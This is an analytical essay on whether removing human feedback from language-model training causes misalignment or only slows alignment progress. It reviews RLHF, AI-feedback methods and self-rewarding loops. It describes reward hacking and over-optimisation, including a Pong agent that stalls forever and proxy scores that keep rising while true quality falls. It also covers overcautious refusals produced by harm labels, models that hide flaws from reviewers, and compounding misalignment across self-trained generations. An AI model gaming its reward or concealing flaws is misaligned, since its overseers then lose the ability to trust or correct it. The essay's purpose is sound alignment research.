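# Does removing human feedback make AI systems misaligned, or only slow alignment progress?

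## What the question asks

Human feedback is any judgement by a person that is used in training an AI system and changes how it behaves, such as a rating, a choice between two answers, a correction or a written principle. Large language models are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and they now also write software and run experiments. Their developers use human feedback because prediction alone does not produce a system that does what people want. Researchers call this property alignment. A system's alignment error is how far its behaviour departs from what the people it serves would endorse on reflection.

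Human judgement is slow and expensive, and people struggle to judge work they do not fully understand, so developers have handed more and more of the judging to other AI systems. Some researchers think that a system without human feedback will move further from what people want with every cycle of training. Others think that alignment would keep improving, only more slowly. Much evidence can seem to support either view until someone specifies exactly what the developers withdrew and which error they measured.

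### How human judgement gets into a model

The best-known procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Researchers first developed it for simulated robots and Atari games, and later applied it to language models. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used it on GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained to predict the next word in web text. They called the result InstructGPT.

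To collect demonstrations, OpenAI first hired 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test. They wrote good answers to prompts that either they or customers had written. OpenAI then trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers, using about 13,000 prompts.

Next, the contractors ranked several of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. The team used these rankings to train a reward model, a separate model that takes a prompt and an answer and predicts, as a single number, how much the contractors would like the answer. Developers usually train reward models by treating the gap between two scores as the log-odds that a person would prefer the higher-scoring answer. A gap of 1 means a 73% chance that the person prefers it, and a gap of 2 means an 88% chance.

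In the last step, reinforcement learning, the language model wrote answers to about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored them, and a training algorithm shifted the language model towards answers with higher scores. The data for this step contained no human labels. So even in the textbook case of training with human feedback, the last step relies on a prediction of human judgement, and anything the contractors overlooked or the reward model learned wrongly can pass into the finished system. If training pushes the score too far, the quality of the answers starts to fall while the score keeps rising, which is called over-optimisation.

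As a remedy built into the procedure, developers can collect new comparisons on the current best model, fit a new reward model, and train again. Ouyang and colleagues did some of this, though most of their comparisons came from models that had only been through the demonstration step.

InstructGPT did well by its developers' standard. The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and they even preferred a version with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Contractors who had supplied no training data liked InstructGPT about as much as those who had. The model could also follow instructions about computer code, and sometimes instructions in other languages, although both were very rare in the training data. These results give some support to the view that alignment can work with fewer people,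 since a modest amount of human judgement seems to improve the model's behaviour well beyond the cases that people judged.

On tasks where the answer should use only information from the prompt, InstructGPT still made things up 21% of the time, down from 41% for GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues said they had aligned the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves, which is narrower than aligning it to "human values". Contractors' approval is a stand-in for alignment, and a person who cannot see a flaw will reward the answer that contains it.

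Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's language-model team for part of the period before InstructGPT, explains why anyone would build on such a stand-in in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argues that the simplest plausible strategies for alignment have people evaluate a system's actions by how much they expect to like the consequences. He contrasts this with writing down formally what humans value. He expects simple versions of his own approach to run into trouble, because consequences are hard to evaluate and a system might behave well until it is too late to correct it. But he points out that many of the proposed repairs have the same basic structure of learning from expensive evaluations.

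The pressure to replace people comes from the expense of human feedback. Christiano favours better feedback made from "combinations of human and AI work", so he does not treat every AI contribution as a loss. He also rejects equating progress in RLHF with progress in alignment. That caution applies to both sides of the dispute, because a system can receive plenty of human feedback and still have a large alignment error.

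### What it means for people to be further away

Feedback distance is how far a training signal is from a human judgement. It can grow in three ways, which need separate names because developers can change one without changing the others.

The human feedback used in training may be months old. Suppose a company fits a reward model to comparisons that contractors made in January and is still training a language model against it in December. The reward model reflects the contractors' opinions of answers from January's language model. By December the system may produce kinds of answer that no contractor ever saw, and the reward model's scores for those are extrapolated from the January comparisons.

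People's judgments may also pass through AI systems before they reach the model being trained. In ordinary RLHF, they pass through one, the reward model. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) adds another by having an AI system make the comparisons. People write principles, an AI system applies them to pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict the AI system's choices, and the language model trains on the reward model's scores. A misreading of the principles at any step carries over to every later step.

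Removing human feedback may also mean that people supply a smaller share of the labels. If contractors make one comparison in ten and an AI system makes the other nine, fresh human judgement still enters training directly, but less often.

These measures can vary independently. A team could rewrite its principles and have an AI system apply them to a million answers within a day, so the human input would be very recent but none of the labels would come from humans. Another team could rely entirely on human comparisons collected three years ago. "Removing human feedback" covers both situations, and a result from one does not necessarily apply to the other.

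Complete removal is a stricter condition. A round is one cycle in which a system produces data or judgements and is then updated based on them. A closed loop is a series of rounds in which people add no new information, including labels, revised principles and corrections. We may learn a lot about what is lost when AI labels replace human labels from an experiment that keeps a human-written list of principles. But if people keep revising that list between rounds, the loop is open.

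### Degradation, slowdown, plateau

If a developer withdraws human feedback and the rounds continue, alignment error may rise from one round to the next (degradation), keep falling but more slowly than it would have with people involved (slowdown), or level off (plateau).

Suppose a system behaves badly in 5% of cases, and human feedback is then removed. If alignment degrades, the rate might rise to 6% in the next round and 7.5% in the one after. If progress only slows, the rate might fall to 4.5% and then 4%, whereas human feedback would have brought it down to 3%. If progress plateaus, the rate might reach 4% and stay there.

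Researchers can detect degradation by comparing a system with its own past. To detect a slowdown, they need a second system that starts from the same place and keeps receiving human feedback, because a slowdown is a claim about what would have happened otherwise. A study without this comparison can show that error kept falling, but not that human feedback was unnecessary, because it can't measure how much faster error would have fallen with it. Researchers who stop a study too early will also mistake a plateau for a slowdown. Whether a plateau is acceptable depends on the error rate at which progress stops, which could be 0.01% or 10%.

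Alignment can also stay the same while capability grows, so that the same error does more harm. This outcome is often confused with degradation. *When AI builds itself*, from the AI company Anthropic, shows how quickly capability has grown, using figures from METR, a research organisation that tests AI capabilities. In March 2024 Claude Opus 3, one of Anthropic's models, could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes, with a 50% success rate. Two years later Claude Opus 4.6 could complete 12-hour tasks at the same rate. The person who requested a four-minute task will usually see a bad decision soon after it is made, but in a 12-hour task hundreds of later decisions may build on it before anybody looks.

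Volume has the same effect. Anjaly Raj's *AI is now building AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic examined more than a billion decisions its internal AI agents made in August 2026 and found that an automatic monitor had blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in total. This figure doesn't measure alignment error, because some of the blocked actions were presumably harmless and a monitor can miss harmful ones. But it shows how a constant rate produces more cases as the number of decisions grows.

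Growing harm therefore doesn't prove growing misalignment, and a slowdown in alignment progress can still be harmful. If the error rate halves while the number of unsupervised actions quadruples, the number of bad actions doubles. Someone who says that losing human feedback "only" slows alignment is assuming that capability won't outpace it.

### A small model of the dispute

The two views are easier to compare as arithmetic. The following model and its numbers are invented for illustration.

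error next round = (1 − c) × (a × error + b)

When one version of a system helps to produce the next, the error it passes on is multiplied by a. Inherited error grows by 10% each round if a = 1.1 and shrinks by 10% if a = 0.9. Each round also adds new error, b, which doesn't depend on earlier error. People find and correct a fraction c of the total error, so c = 0 means no human correction. Each run below starts with an error of 5%.

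| Setting | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1.1, b = 0.01, c = 0.3 | 3.6% | 3.2% | 3.0% |
| a = 1.1, b = 0.01, c = 0 | 14% | 29% | keeps rising |
| a = 0.9, b = 0.001, c = 0.3 | 0.67% | 0.24% | 0.19% |
| a = 0.9, b = 0.001, c = 0 | 3.4% | 2.4% | 1.0% |

If a = 1.1, removing human feedback makes a falling error rise, whereas if a = 0.9 the error falls either way. So the dispute is largely about whether a exceeds 1 when nobody corrects the system, and both answers are plausible. A system that trains its successor may pass on its own blind spots in a stronger form. Anthropic lists this as a possible future, in which rare misalignment could compound from model to model. It also lists the opposite possibility, that models become good enough at research to find alignment solutions people have missed.

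Correction by AI systems counts toward a, because c includes only what people fix. The argument therefore depends heavily on how good AI checkers are. Anthropic already has Claude review every proposed change to its code, and Anthropic found in a retrospective test that such a review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. This is encouraging for software, but bugs that have caused an incident are a fairly easy test, and a checker that shares a blind spot with the system it checks could do much worse on flaws in values or conduct.

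The runs with a = 0.9 are the ones people presumably have in mind when they say that removing human feedback only slows things down. Even here that is not quite right. The error settles where one round's value equals the next, which works out at

(1 − c) × b / (1 − (1 − c) × a)

as long as (1 − c) × a is below 1. With people correcting 30% the floor is 0.19%. Without them it is 1.0%, about five times as high, and no number of extra rounds will close the gap. Removing people raises the floor as well as slowing the approach to it. "Only slows" is strictly true only if b is zero, because then both floors are zero too. It is hard to think of a real training process where b would be zero, given that new rounds tend to bring new tasks and new ways to get them wrong.

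In a short experiment, the error rate when human feedback stops can therefore matter as much as the trend that follows. If people bring the error down to 0.19% in the well-behaved setting and then stop giving feedback, it climbs to about 0.7% over the next ten rounds, on its way to 1.0%. This is degradation by the definition above for as long as the climb lasts, but a is below 1, so the error levels off. Researchers running a short study would see only the rise and could easily report a collapse in progress. If the same system started at 5%, they would see steady improvement without people.

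The model also applies when human feedback is only partly withdrawn. With a = 1.1, people must correct just over 9% of the error in each round for it to settle, and about 23% to keep it from rising above the initial 5%. If they correct 10%, the error settles at 90%. If a developer reports only that humans are still "in the loop", readers can't tell which of these situations applies.

Real systems will differ from the model in several ways. The model uses one number for all error, though a rude answer and a hidden act of sabotage have little in common. It also assumes that people correct the same fraction of every kind of error, when in practice they correct what they can see. Christiano discusses the concern that RLHF produces models that avoid behaviour that looks bad, while some bad behaviour looks fine. For errors like these, c may be close to zero even with a full team of reviewers, so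 the table's rows without people could already describe them. People also add errors of their own. A contractor who prefers a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one increases b, and replacing that contractor with a more accurate AI judge would lower it.

### Recursive self-improvement and the work people still do

The constant a is probably the model's weakest assumption, because AI systems have begun to help determine it. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems designing and training their own successors, which then do the same. Anthropic uses the term only for a system that could do this fully autonomously, and says it has not reached that point.

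Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, describe ordinary learning as h = A(B, E), where a learning system A turns experience E into behaviour h, guided by built-in preferences B that determine how it generalises beyond what it has observed. In most machine learning, a person fixes B in advance. In their account, self-improvement becomes recursive when a system can revise the rule by which it updates B and then use the revised rule in later cycles. Human approval may remain part of the process, so a company could have recursive self-improvement without a closed loop if its staff still sign off on each change.

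In the error model, a can therefore shift between rounds. Pu and colleagues warn that a change to the improvement mechanism may invalidate earlier verification results. If a team measures a = 0.9 in the first three rounds and the system then rewrites the procedure for the fourth, the team has to measure a again, because the first measurement was of the old procedure.

Anthropic and OpenAI both report that people are still involved in their AI research. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, measured in August, up from less than 1% in February. Raj explains that "leads" means the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises, and that Claude was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents had a 46% success rate in October,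 up from 23% in March, on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. OpenAI adds that humans are still central to the work.

Both companies were measuring themselves. The closest to an outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. According to The Indian Express' account of the assessment, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), people remain in control of the process, but METR saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon".

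Supervision is also the hardest part of the job to speed up. Anthropic says that human code review has already become a bottleneck as Claude writes more of the code. A company in that position can slow down, hire more reviewers, or have people check a smaller fraction of the AI's output. Unless AI assistance makes each human check catch more, the last option lowers c, even if no one decided to remove human feedback.

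## Optimising against human feedback that is no longer renewed

The smallest reduction in human feedback is to keep using the judgements already collected but stop collecting new ones. The reward model then stays the same while the system being trained against it changes.

### Endless rallies in Pong

Researchers ran into this problem in the work that first scaled up this kind of training. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari player and asked which clip they preferred. The agent trained against a reward predictor fitted to these choices, and people continued to compare clips of its latest behaviour throughout training, though less often as it went on.

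The team removed parts of the procedure one at a time to see which mattered. One variant used only comparisons gathered at the beginning of training. The labels came from an oracle that read the task's real score, not from people, so none were mistaken. The variants also had about the same number of labels, 700 for the robot tasks and 5,500 for Atari. The predictor trained only on early comparisons still did poorly. In Pong it sometimes produced agents that avoided losing points but never scored, so the same rally repeated endlessly.

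Christiano and colleagues explain that the agent had begun to play in ways the early clips didn't cover, so the predictor captured only part of the true reward. An untrained Pong player loses almost every point, so the early clips presumably contained plenty of information about losing but very little about winning. They conclude that human feedback "needs to be intertwined with RL learning rather than provided statically".

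But an agent that never loses a point plays better than an untrained one. This agent had therefore improved, though less than agents that kept receiving feedback, which looks more like a plateau than degradation. Researchers have to track the true score through a whole run to find out whether it falls.

### Why the true score rises and then falls

Tracking the true score with human judges is expensive, because people have to rate many answers at every stage. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the judges with the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They called this the "gold" model and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team trained smaller proxy reward models on 90,000 of them. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and measured how the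 gold score changed.

They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy's favourite wins. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. In both cases they measured how far the optimised model's answers had moved from the starting model's, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they separate. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for the best of 1,000 answers. With d as the square root of this divergence, and R as the gain in gold score over the starting model, the curves that fitted were

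best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α sets how quickly the true score improves early on, and β sets how quickly that improvement diminishes. Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trial and error, but they chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still fit when they tested it up to n = 60,000.

The table works through the reinforcement learning formula with invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.4.

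| Distance d | KL divergence | True score R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.78 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.35 |
| 12 | 144 | 0.07 |
| 16 | 256 | −1.74 |

The true score peaks at about d = 4.5, and a little past d = 12 the model is no better than when it started. The proxy score keeps climbing throughout, so a developer who watches only that score would think the model was still improving.

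Part of the shortfall comes from noise. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus a random error. Selecting the answers with the highest proxy scores then favours answers with large positive errors as well as good answers. If the true score and the error both follow bell curves, the fraction of a proxy gain that is real is, on average, the variance of the true score divided by the combined variance of the true score and the error. When the error's variance is a third of the true score's, three quarters of the gain is real. The true score therefore still rises with the proxy score, but by less.

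For the true score to fall, its relationship to the proxy score has to change during training. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. If longer answers were usually better in the comparisons, the proxy learns to reward length. Early in training, the answers still resemble those in the comparisons, so longer answers are still better and quality improves. Further optimisation then pushes answers to lengths that no judge ever saw, where extra words no longer help. Gao and colleagues expect this mechanism to account for most of the β term.

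One example is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The proxy's top choice among ten answers was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Its top choice among 100 was an answer about a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold score to −0.34. Among 30,000 answers, the top choice was a pothole, which the gold model rated slightly above the sponge. Scores on single questions vary erratically like this, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many questions.

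The gold score declined less when the proxy was larger or trained on more comparisons. Four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but making four passes through the same data instead of one left it unchanged. So, at least in this experiment, developers could not make up for missing judgements by training more on the existing ones. Adding a penalty for moving away from the starting model did not help much either, because the gold score followed the same curve and only stopped earlier along it.

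### What renewed labels add

Gao and colleagues also calculated how much fresh labels should help. If a developer divides training into k equal stretches and collects new comparisons before each one, the final true score rises by β × d × log k, assuming that α and β stay constant and the distances add up. In the example above, a model at d = 8 scores 1.35 without renewal. Renewing the labels once, halfway through, raises the score to 3.56, because each stretch covers a distance of 4 and adds 1.78. Renewal does not reduce the part of the shortfall that comes from noise.

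These assumptions are generous because they let each new stretch of optimisation gain as much as the first. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested renewing the feedback over four rounds. In each round, the current language model answered 1,000 instructions, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled the answers, and they trained a new proxy and optimised against it. Over-optimisation tended to shrink from round to round, and the gold score rose. For most methods, though, the gains diminished after three rounds, and a small amount of over-optimisation remained after four with every method tested.

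They found that training each new proxy on all the comparisons collected so far worked much better than training it on only the latest batch. If age itself made comparisons harmful, discarding the old ones should have helped. Old labels seem to remain useful, and the problem seems to be what they don't cover.

Restarting each round from the original model was robust, but it limited how far optimisation could go. Models that carried over some or all of the previous round's training often failed to recover from early over-optimisation, even with fresh labels. A developer who stops collecting feedback and resumes only after the model has been over-optimised may therefore end up worse off than one who never stopped. The language model in these experiments had only 410 million parameters, so they would be worth repeating at a larger scale.

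Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much improvement a fixed set of comparisons can support at all. In their simplified model the true quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M answers, and nobody has any reason to expect an answer outside that set to be better than average. The most a system can do is pick the best of the answers it knows about, and the best of many random draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. The resulting limit is

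gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the permitted KL divergence and p is the share of answers relevant to a given prompt. At first K is the smaller term and more optimisation helps. Once K passes the other term, the comparisons are the constraint and further optimisation can't raise the limit.

They tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best true score that each proxy could reach followed √(log M), which explained 97% to 99% of the variation with noise-free labels and about 95% or 96% with noisy ones. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by only 40%. Each new human label therefore adds less, which may be why Wolf and colleagues' gains tailed off. But Aouad and colleagues' theory assumes that the pairs are chosen without knowing how good the answers are. Developers who renew feedback compare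 the outputs of the latest model, so they may do better than the theory predicts.

Frozen feedback limits how good a system can get, but optimising further need not make the system worse. In the proof, the proxy gives each answer its expected true quality given the comparisons, so answers that nobody has compared get an average score. Optimising harder against such a proxy never lowers the expected true score. So frozen feedback doesn't have to produce the fall that Gao and colleagues measured, which comes from reward models that give high scores to unfamiliar answers without good grounds.

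*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) uses several reward models and trains on a cautious combination of their scores, such as the lowest. A strange answer that scores high on one model and low on another then gets little credit. Aouad and colleagues also list ensembles and other pessimistic ways of scoring among the methods that can reduce over-optimisation. These methods need no new human labels, but the models' scores have to differ where the models are wrong, and models trained on the same comparisons may share the same gaps. Christiano and colleagues already averaged three predictors by default, and their Pong agent still went wrong when the comparisons all came from early play.

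### Two formal accounts

So far the labels have been correct about the cases they cover. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, considers feedback that is biased on some share s of cases. The argument imagines two possible worlds that agree everywhere except on these hard cases, where they have different right answers. In one world the labels on hard cases favour the better answer with probability ½ + ε, and in the other with probability ½ − ε. Labels on the remaining cases are coin flips and carry no information about which world is the real one. A learner that guesses the wrong world loses an amount γ. After n comparisons, whatever the method, its expected loss in the worse of the two worlds is at least

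(γ/4) × exp(−n × s × κ), with κ = 4ε × artanh(2ε)

The exponent is the evidence the learner can collect. About n × s of its comparisons fall on hard cases, and each contributes at most κ. If 1% of cases are hard and ε is 0.05, the minimum loss is about 20% of γ after 1,000 comparisons and about 3% after 10,000. If collection stops at 1,000, further training cannot bring the guaranteed loss below about 20% of γ. Like the earlier error model, the theorem sets a floor on the loss but does not imply that the loss grows, so the paper's subtitle, *Why the Gap Always Wins*, claims more than the theorem proves.

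Gaikwad's remedy is an oracle that identifies hard cases. With the same numbers, about 460 comparisons on flagged cases would reduce the expected loss to a tenth of γ, but finding that many would require searching about 46,000 cases.

The remedy only works if the labels look different in the two worlds, and it isn't clear that they do. Suppose people choose answer A over answer B 55% of the time. This could be because A is better and labels favour the better answer 55% of the time, or because B is better and labels favour the better answer 45% of the time. No number of comparisons can separate these two situations, with or without an oracle that flags them. The lower bound still holds, but a consistent bias may be much harder to fix than the formula suggests, and renewing the same kind of feedback would not fix it. Gaikwad also describes how to run experiments but reports no results.

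Gaikwad also argues that the share of hard cases rises with optimisation pressure if optimisation gives more weight to cases with high proxy scores and hard cases tend to have high proxy scores. The mathematics is sound, but Gaikwad asserts without proof that hard cases have higher scores.

Chojecki (2025), in *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play*, describes a system that produces answers, scores them itself, and updates on the scores. A coefficient ρ measures how well the internal score agrees with the true one, which in this paper is performance on a set of tests. Chojecki derives a condition under which a small update should improve the true score on average. When ρ is small, the condition is roughly that ρ must exceed

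ηL(σ_G² + σ_V²) / (2‖g‖²)

where η is the size of the update step, L bounds how sharply the true score curves, the two variances measure noise in producing and in scoring answers, and g is the direction in which the true score rises fastest. Larger steps and noisier scoring both require better agreement.

Chojecki then supposes that ρ falls in proportion to how much the system's parameters change, until something restores it, such as new human data, a stronger teacher or a better checker. If the agreement ρ starts at 1 and drops by 0.05 for every unit of change, it reaches a threshold of 0.4 after 12 units. Halving the step size halves the threshold to 0.2, so the system can change by 16 units before it needs refreshing.

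Chojecki assumes that agreement decays without people ("We model this heuristically") and neither derives the decay nor measures its rate, so the model is not evidence that agreement really declines this way. The condition for improvement is sufficient but not necessary, so falling below the threshold means only that improvement is no longer guaranteed. Wolf and colleagues' results also suggest that a refresh restores less than Chojecki's model implies, because fresh labels often failed to correct an AI model that had already over-optimised.

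### Old labels or too much pressure?

Gao and colleagues' experiments varied how far optimisation went, but not the age of the labels. Each proxy learned from a single set of comparisons, and the gold model's preferences stayed fixed. A developer could stay on the rising part of the curve by training lightly against three-year-old comparisons, or go well past the peak by training hard against yesterday's. On this evidence, the damage comes from optimising too far against a fixed proxy. Months without new labels matter mainly because developers tend to do a lot of training in them, so d is probably a better measure of feedback distance than time.

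Labels can also go stale because people change their minds and circumstances change. A judgement that was right in January may be wrong in December even if nobody has trained the model in between, so stopping training early would not help. Experiments with an unchanging gold model can't detect this problem.

Stopping early does work against over-optimisation, but someone has to know when to stop. The proxy score doesn't show when, because it is still rising when the true score peaks. Gao and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues could locate the peak using a gold model. Developers of real systems have to ask people or rely on a limit worked out in earlier training runs. The second option has some support, since Gao and colleagues found that language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance. However, they warn that their laws may break down for systems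 capable of actively manipulating the proxy, which their models were too weak to do. An automatic check could also replace people, but a check that never changes is another fixed proxy.

A developer can therefore stop collecting labels for training without much danger, as long as people keep judging samples of the output and can stop the optimisation. If people stop judging samples too and optimisation continues, the output will probably get worse. If the developer stops optimising in time, progress will plateau. I don't expect progress to continue at a slower rate in either case, because a fixed set of comparisons can support only limited improvement.

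Renewing the feedback pushes that limit back, but the new feedback might not have to come from people. Wolf and colleagues got their fresh labels from a larger reward model standing in for people, and their results show the value of new information about what the current model is doing.

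## Replacing human labels with AI labels

An AI system can label answers about as fast as a model writes them, so developers who switch to AI labels can keep their feedback up to date as the model changes. However, the model then learns from the AI labeler's mistakes instead of people's. Scattered mistakes may do little harm, but if the labeler makes the same mistake every time, the model will learn it.

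### Constitutional AI

The best-known method of this kind comes from Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath et al., 2022), which trained an assistant to avoid harmful answers without human labels of harmfulness. Instead, AI systems applied a "constitution" of principles that the researchers wrote in plain English.

In the 2022 paper "Constitutional AI", Anthropic researchers started with a model already trained with human feedback to be helpful, but not to avoid harm. They gave it prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour. In one example, a user wanted to hack into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommended an app. The researchers then told the model to criticise its answer according to a principle and rewrite it. In the new version, the model called hacking an invasion of privacy and advised against it. The model went through this cycle four times for each prompt, with a randomly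 chosen principle each time. The researchers then trained a fresh model to imitate the rewritten answers, along with ordinary helpful answers so that it would stay useful.

The criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, but the rewritten answers were generally less harmful. With large models, asking for a rewrite without first asking for a criticism worked about as well.

In the second stage, the newly trained model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate feedback model read both answers and one of 16 principles, such as choosing what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely say. The team recorded the probability that the feedback model gave to each answer, so the data reflected how close each comparison was. They trained a reward model (which they call a preference model) on AI comparisons about harm and human comparisons about helpfulness. Finally,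 they trained the assistant against the reward model's scores, as in ordinary RLHF.

This loop was open by the definition used here, because people still contributed a great deal. They wrote the principles, the worked examples for the models, and 42,496 of the 182,831 harmful prompts. They also made all 135,296 comparisons about helpfulness, about 43% of the comparisons behind the reward model. People also noticed the effects of over-optimisation. Assistants that trained for too long became overly harsh or told users "you are valued, valid, and cared for" in answer to almost any harmful prompt. The team rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help.

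Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels for harm, and it almost never gave evasive answers. But the comparison favoured the AI labels, because the human labels followed older instructions. Anthropic had asked workers to choose the less harmful answer, which tended to reward refusing to engage. For the new tests, it told workers to prefer answers that explained their objections. The AI labels followed this newer standard, which probably accounts for some of the assistant's advantage. Still, the ease of updating AI labels is a real advantage, because a developer who changes their mind can rewrite a sentence of the instructions and relabel everything.

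Bai and colleagues also warned that needing less human feedback makes it easier to deploy systems that people have not thoroughly tested or observed.

### A fairer comparison with human labels

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) compared human and AI labels under more equal conditions. The researchers trained two copies of a small version of Google's PaLM 2 model in the same way, except that one learned from comparisons made by people and the other from comparisons made by a larger PaLM 2 model. People then judged both models' outputs.

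| Human verdict | Trained on AI labels | Trained on human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: preferred to the starting model's | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful dialogue: preferred to the starting model's | 63% | 64% |
| Answers to harmful prompts: rated harmless | 88% | 76% |

The starting model's answers were harmless 64% of the time. People preferred the model trained with AI labels to the one trained with human labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% of the time for helpful dialogue, so there was no detectable difference. Lee and colleagues estimate that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

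On summaries, the large labeller agreed with people 78% of the time. Human annotators agree with one another on 73% to 77% of such comparisons, but the AI labeller's test was easier because it included only examples where the annotators had been confident. A labeller no bigger than the model in training agreed with people only 62.7% of the time, yet people still preferred the model trained on its labels to the starting model 68% of the time.

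Averaging may explain how such poor labels worked. If a labeller is right 62.7% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority vote of 25 labels is right about 90% of the time. A reward model does something similar when it learns from thousands of related comparisons. But if the labeller always prefers longer answers, for example, more labels only strengthen the reward model's tendency to score longer answers higher.

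The AI labellers had one systematic bias: they favoured answers because of their position in the prompt. Lee and colleagues knew about this bias, so they showed the labellers each pair in both orders and averaged the results. They warn that other biases could pass from the labeller into the trained model and grow, and recommend that trained human experts remain the standard in medicine, law and employment.

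These experiments show that AI labels can replace human labels for one round of training on tasks where people can check the outcome, but they don't show what happens when the trained model becomes the next judge.

### Models that judge their own answers

Critics objected early on that a model trained on its own feedback could amplify its existing failures, though they granted that experiments at the time had found more benefit than harm. Lee and colleagues found further benefit when they trained a model against scores from a frozen copy of itself. In helpful dialogue, people preferred the trained model to the starting model 66% of the time. Other researchers have since let the scoring model change along with the model being trained.

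In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) first trained Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to judge an answer. An AI model wrote the example judgements, but the team kept only those that ranked answers in the same order as people had.

The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each out of five. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed a pair. The team trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one and needs no separate reward model. The updated model wrote and judged the answers for the next round.

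After the first self-judged round, GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to its predecessor's on 55.5% of test prompts and the predecessor's on 11.7%. After the second round, the figures were 47.7% and 12.5%. The model improved on most kinds of task, but not on mathematics or logical reasoning, and Yuan and colleagues conclude that the method mainly helps a model use its existing knowledge. They ran no further rounds and expected the gains to level off in practice.

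Two follow-up studies ran for longer. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) repeated the method on a smaller model and tried a version in which the model also judges its own judgements and trains on those verdicts. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) tested a different method against a baseline that used an AI judge. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a standard test that compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo.

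| Method and model | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 | Iteration 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding, Llama 2 70B | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% | not run |
| Self-rewarding, Llama 3 8B | 26.9% | 30.4% | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| Meta-rewarding, Llama 3 8B | 27.9% | 32.7% | 35.5% | 39.4% |
| AI-judge baseline, Llama 3 8B | 20.3% | 21.8% | 16.9% | not run |

The rows have different starting points, and the first iteration in the top row used only the initial examples, so only the trend within each row means much. Self-rewarding almost stopped helping at the fourth iteration. The AI-judge baseline got worse at the third iteration and ended worse than at its first. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* suggests that using the same prompts in every round may have caused the drop. Meta-rewarding was still improving when its experiment ended, so when gains stop depends on the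 method.

None of these comparisons included a model that kept receiving human feedback, so they can't show whether removing it slowed progress. The loops also relied on outside models. Yuan and colleagues used Claude 2, another company's model, to choose when to stop training within each round, and a fixed model wrote the new prompts.

A model's ratings of its own answers may also be unreliable. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, point out that a model trained this way provides two ways to compare answers. One is to ask the model to score them. The other is to check which answer DPO has made more likely compared with a reference version of the model. When they ran self-rewarding training on a 7-billion-parameter model, the two methods disagreed on 49.5% of new pairs in the first iteration and 52.5%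 in the third, about as often as if each had picked at random.

Zhou and colleagues then penalised disagreement during training and used only the pairs the judges agreed on. This improved the model's win rate by 14% without new human labels. It is a good sign for AI-only training, although two judges inside one model can agree and both be wrong.

### How a loop can improve and amplify failures at once

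*Why Self-Rewarding Works*, a theoretical paper from 2026, offers guarantees for loops like these. In the version of self-reward that *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses, the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the model already gives it. In the ideal case, where training finds the exact optimum, each round changes the probabilities as follows:

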